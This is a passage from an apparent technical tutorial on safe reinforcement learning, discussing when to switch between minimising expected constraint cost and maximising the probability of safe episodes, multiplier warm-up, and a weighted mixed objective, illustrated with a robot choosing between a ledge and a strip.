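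The obvious test for switching is to count safe episodes. Expected cost is a poor substitute because its relationship to the safety probability depends on whether violations cluster. If violations are rare and independent, the safety probability is about $e^{-J}$, where $J$ is the expected number of violations per episode, so three expected violations give a probability of about 5% regardless of episode length. If violations cluster, this formula can greatly underestimate the safety probability. SB-TRPO's policy on Point Goal had an average cost of 18, for which the formula gives a safety probability of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, but the actual probability was 0.68.

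The number of safe episodes in a single batch is noisy, so the rule needs two thresholds to avoid switching repeatedly. For example, training could switch from minimising cost to maximising the safety probability when at least ten of 200 episodes are safe, and return to cost when three or fewer are. A policy that is safe in 2% of episodes would then trigger the switch to safety probability less than 1% of the time, and one that is safe in 5% would trigger the return to cost about 1% of the time. With 20 episodes per update, as on Safety-Gymnasium, the algorithm would have to pool ten updates to apply this rule, and the policy would change between them.

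Waiting for safe episodes can also fail altogether. Suppose the robot initially takes the ledge in 5% of its runs and the strip in the rest. Then 4% of its runs are safe, just below the threshold. Minimising expected cost makes the robot take the ledge even less often, so the safety probability falls towards zero and the switch never happens.

### Falling back after a switch

The main risk just after a switch is that the multiplier is too low. If Safe Primal-Dual starts with $\lambda = 0$ and 5% of episodes are safe, $\lambda$ rises by about 0.0018 per episode. At that rate, it would take around 11,000 episodes to reach 20, the value from the navigation task. Until then, reward has too much influence and may undo the progress on safety.

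This kind of setback can lead to further setbacks. If $q$ slips from 0.97 to 0.95 in the 100-step example, only 0.6% of episodes are safe, or about one per batch of 200. The safety gradient is then much smaller and noisier, just when it is most needed. The cost gradient keeps its full size, so the algorithm should be able to return to it. A designer could also ignore reward until the policy reaches the safety target, or start with a larger $\lambda$.

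Starting with a large multiplier is also risky when the target is close to 1. Peng and colleagues trained their car-following policy with a 99.9% target from five starting policies that were safe less than half the time. With an ordinary running sum of shortfalls, the policy soon became completely safe but stayed too cautious and earned little reward. At a safety probability of 1, the sum shrinks by only 0.001 per update, so ten updates at a shortfall of 0.5 take 5,000 updates to undo.

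They solved this by making the running sum depend on the measured safety probability. The sum doesn't change while the policy is more than 20 percentage points short of its target. It grows at 30% of the normal speed when the shortfall is between 5 and 20 points, and at full speed when it is below 5. A separate term still responds to the current shortfall. With this rule, the policy met the target and earned more reward. The same idea could make a switch more gradual. However, they estimated the safety probability from 4,096 simulated episodes per update, and a real robot would have far fewer.

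### Mixing the two objectives

Instead of switching, an algorithm could maximise a weighted combination,

$$P_{\text{safe}}(\pi) - w\,J_c(\pi),$$

with a small positive weight $w$. In the 100-step example without discounting, $w = 0.05$ gives the cost term a constant derivative of 5 with respect to $q$. The safety term's derivative is negligible by comparison at $q = 0.90$, about equal at 0.97 and roughly seven times as large at 0.99. The emphasis therefore moves from cost to safety probability without a threshold, and it moves back by itself if the policy gets worse.

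The combination also helps with the strip and the ledge. With $w = 0.05$, the strip scores $0 - 0.05 = -0.05$ and the ledge scores $0.8 - 0.10 = 0.70$, so the objective favours the ledge even if the robot rarely takes it at first. The algorithm still needs a few runs on the ledge to estimate the gradient.

The weight is another setting to choose, and a poor choice can again rank a less safe policy above a safer one. With $w = 0.05$, avoiding 20 expected violations raises the score as much as increasing the safety probability from 0 to 1. If a slip on the ledge caused 100 violations instead of ten, the ledge's expected cost would be 20 and its score would be $-0.2$, so the strip would again score higher. Lowering $w$ as safe episodes become more common would reduce this risk, since the cost term matters most when they are rare.
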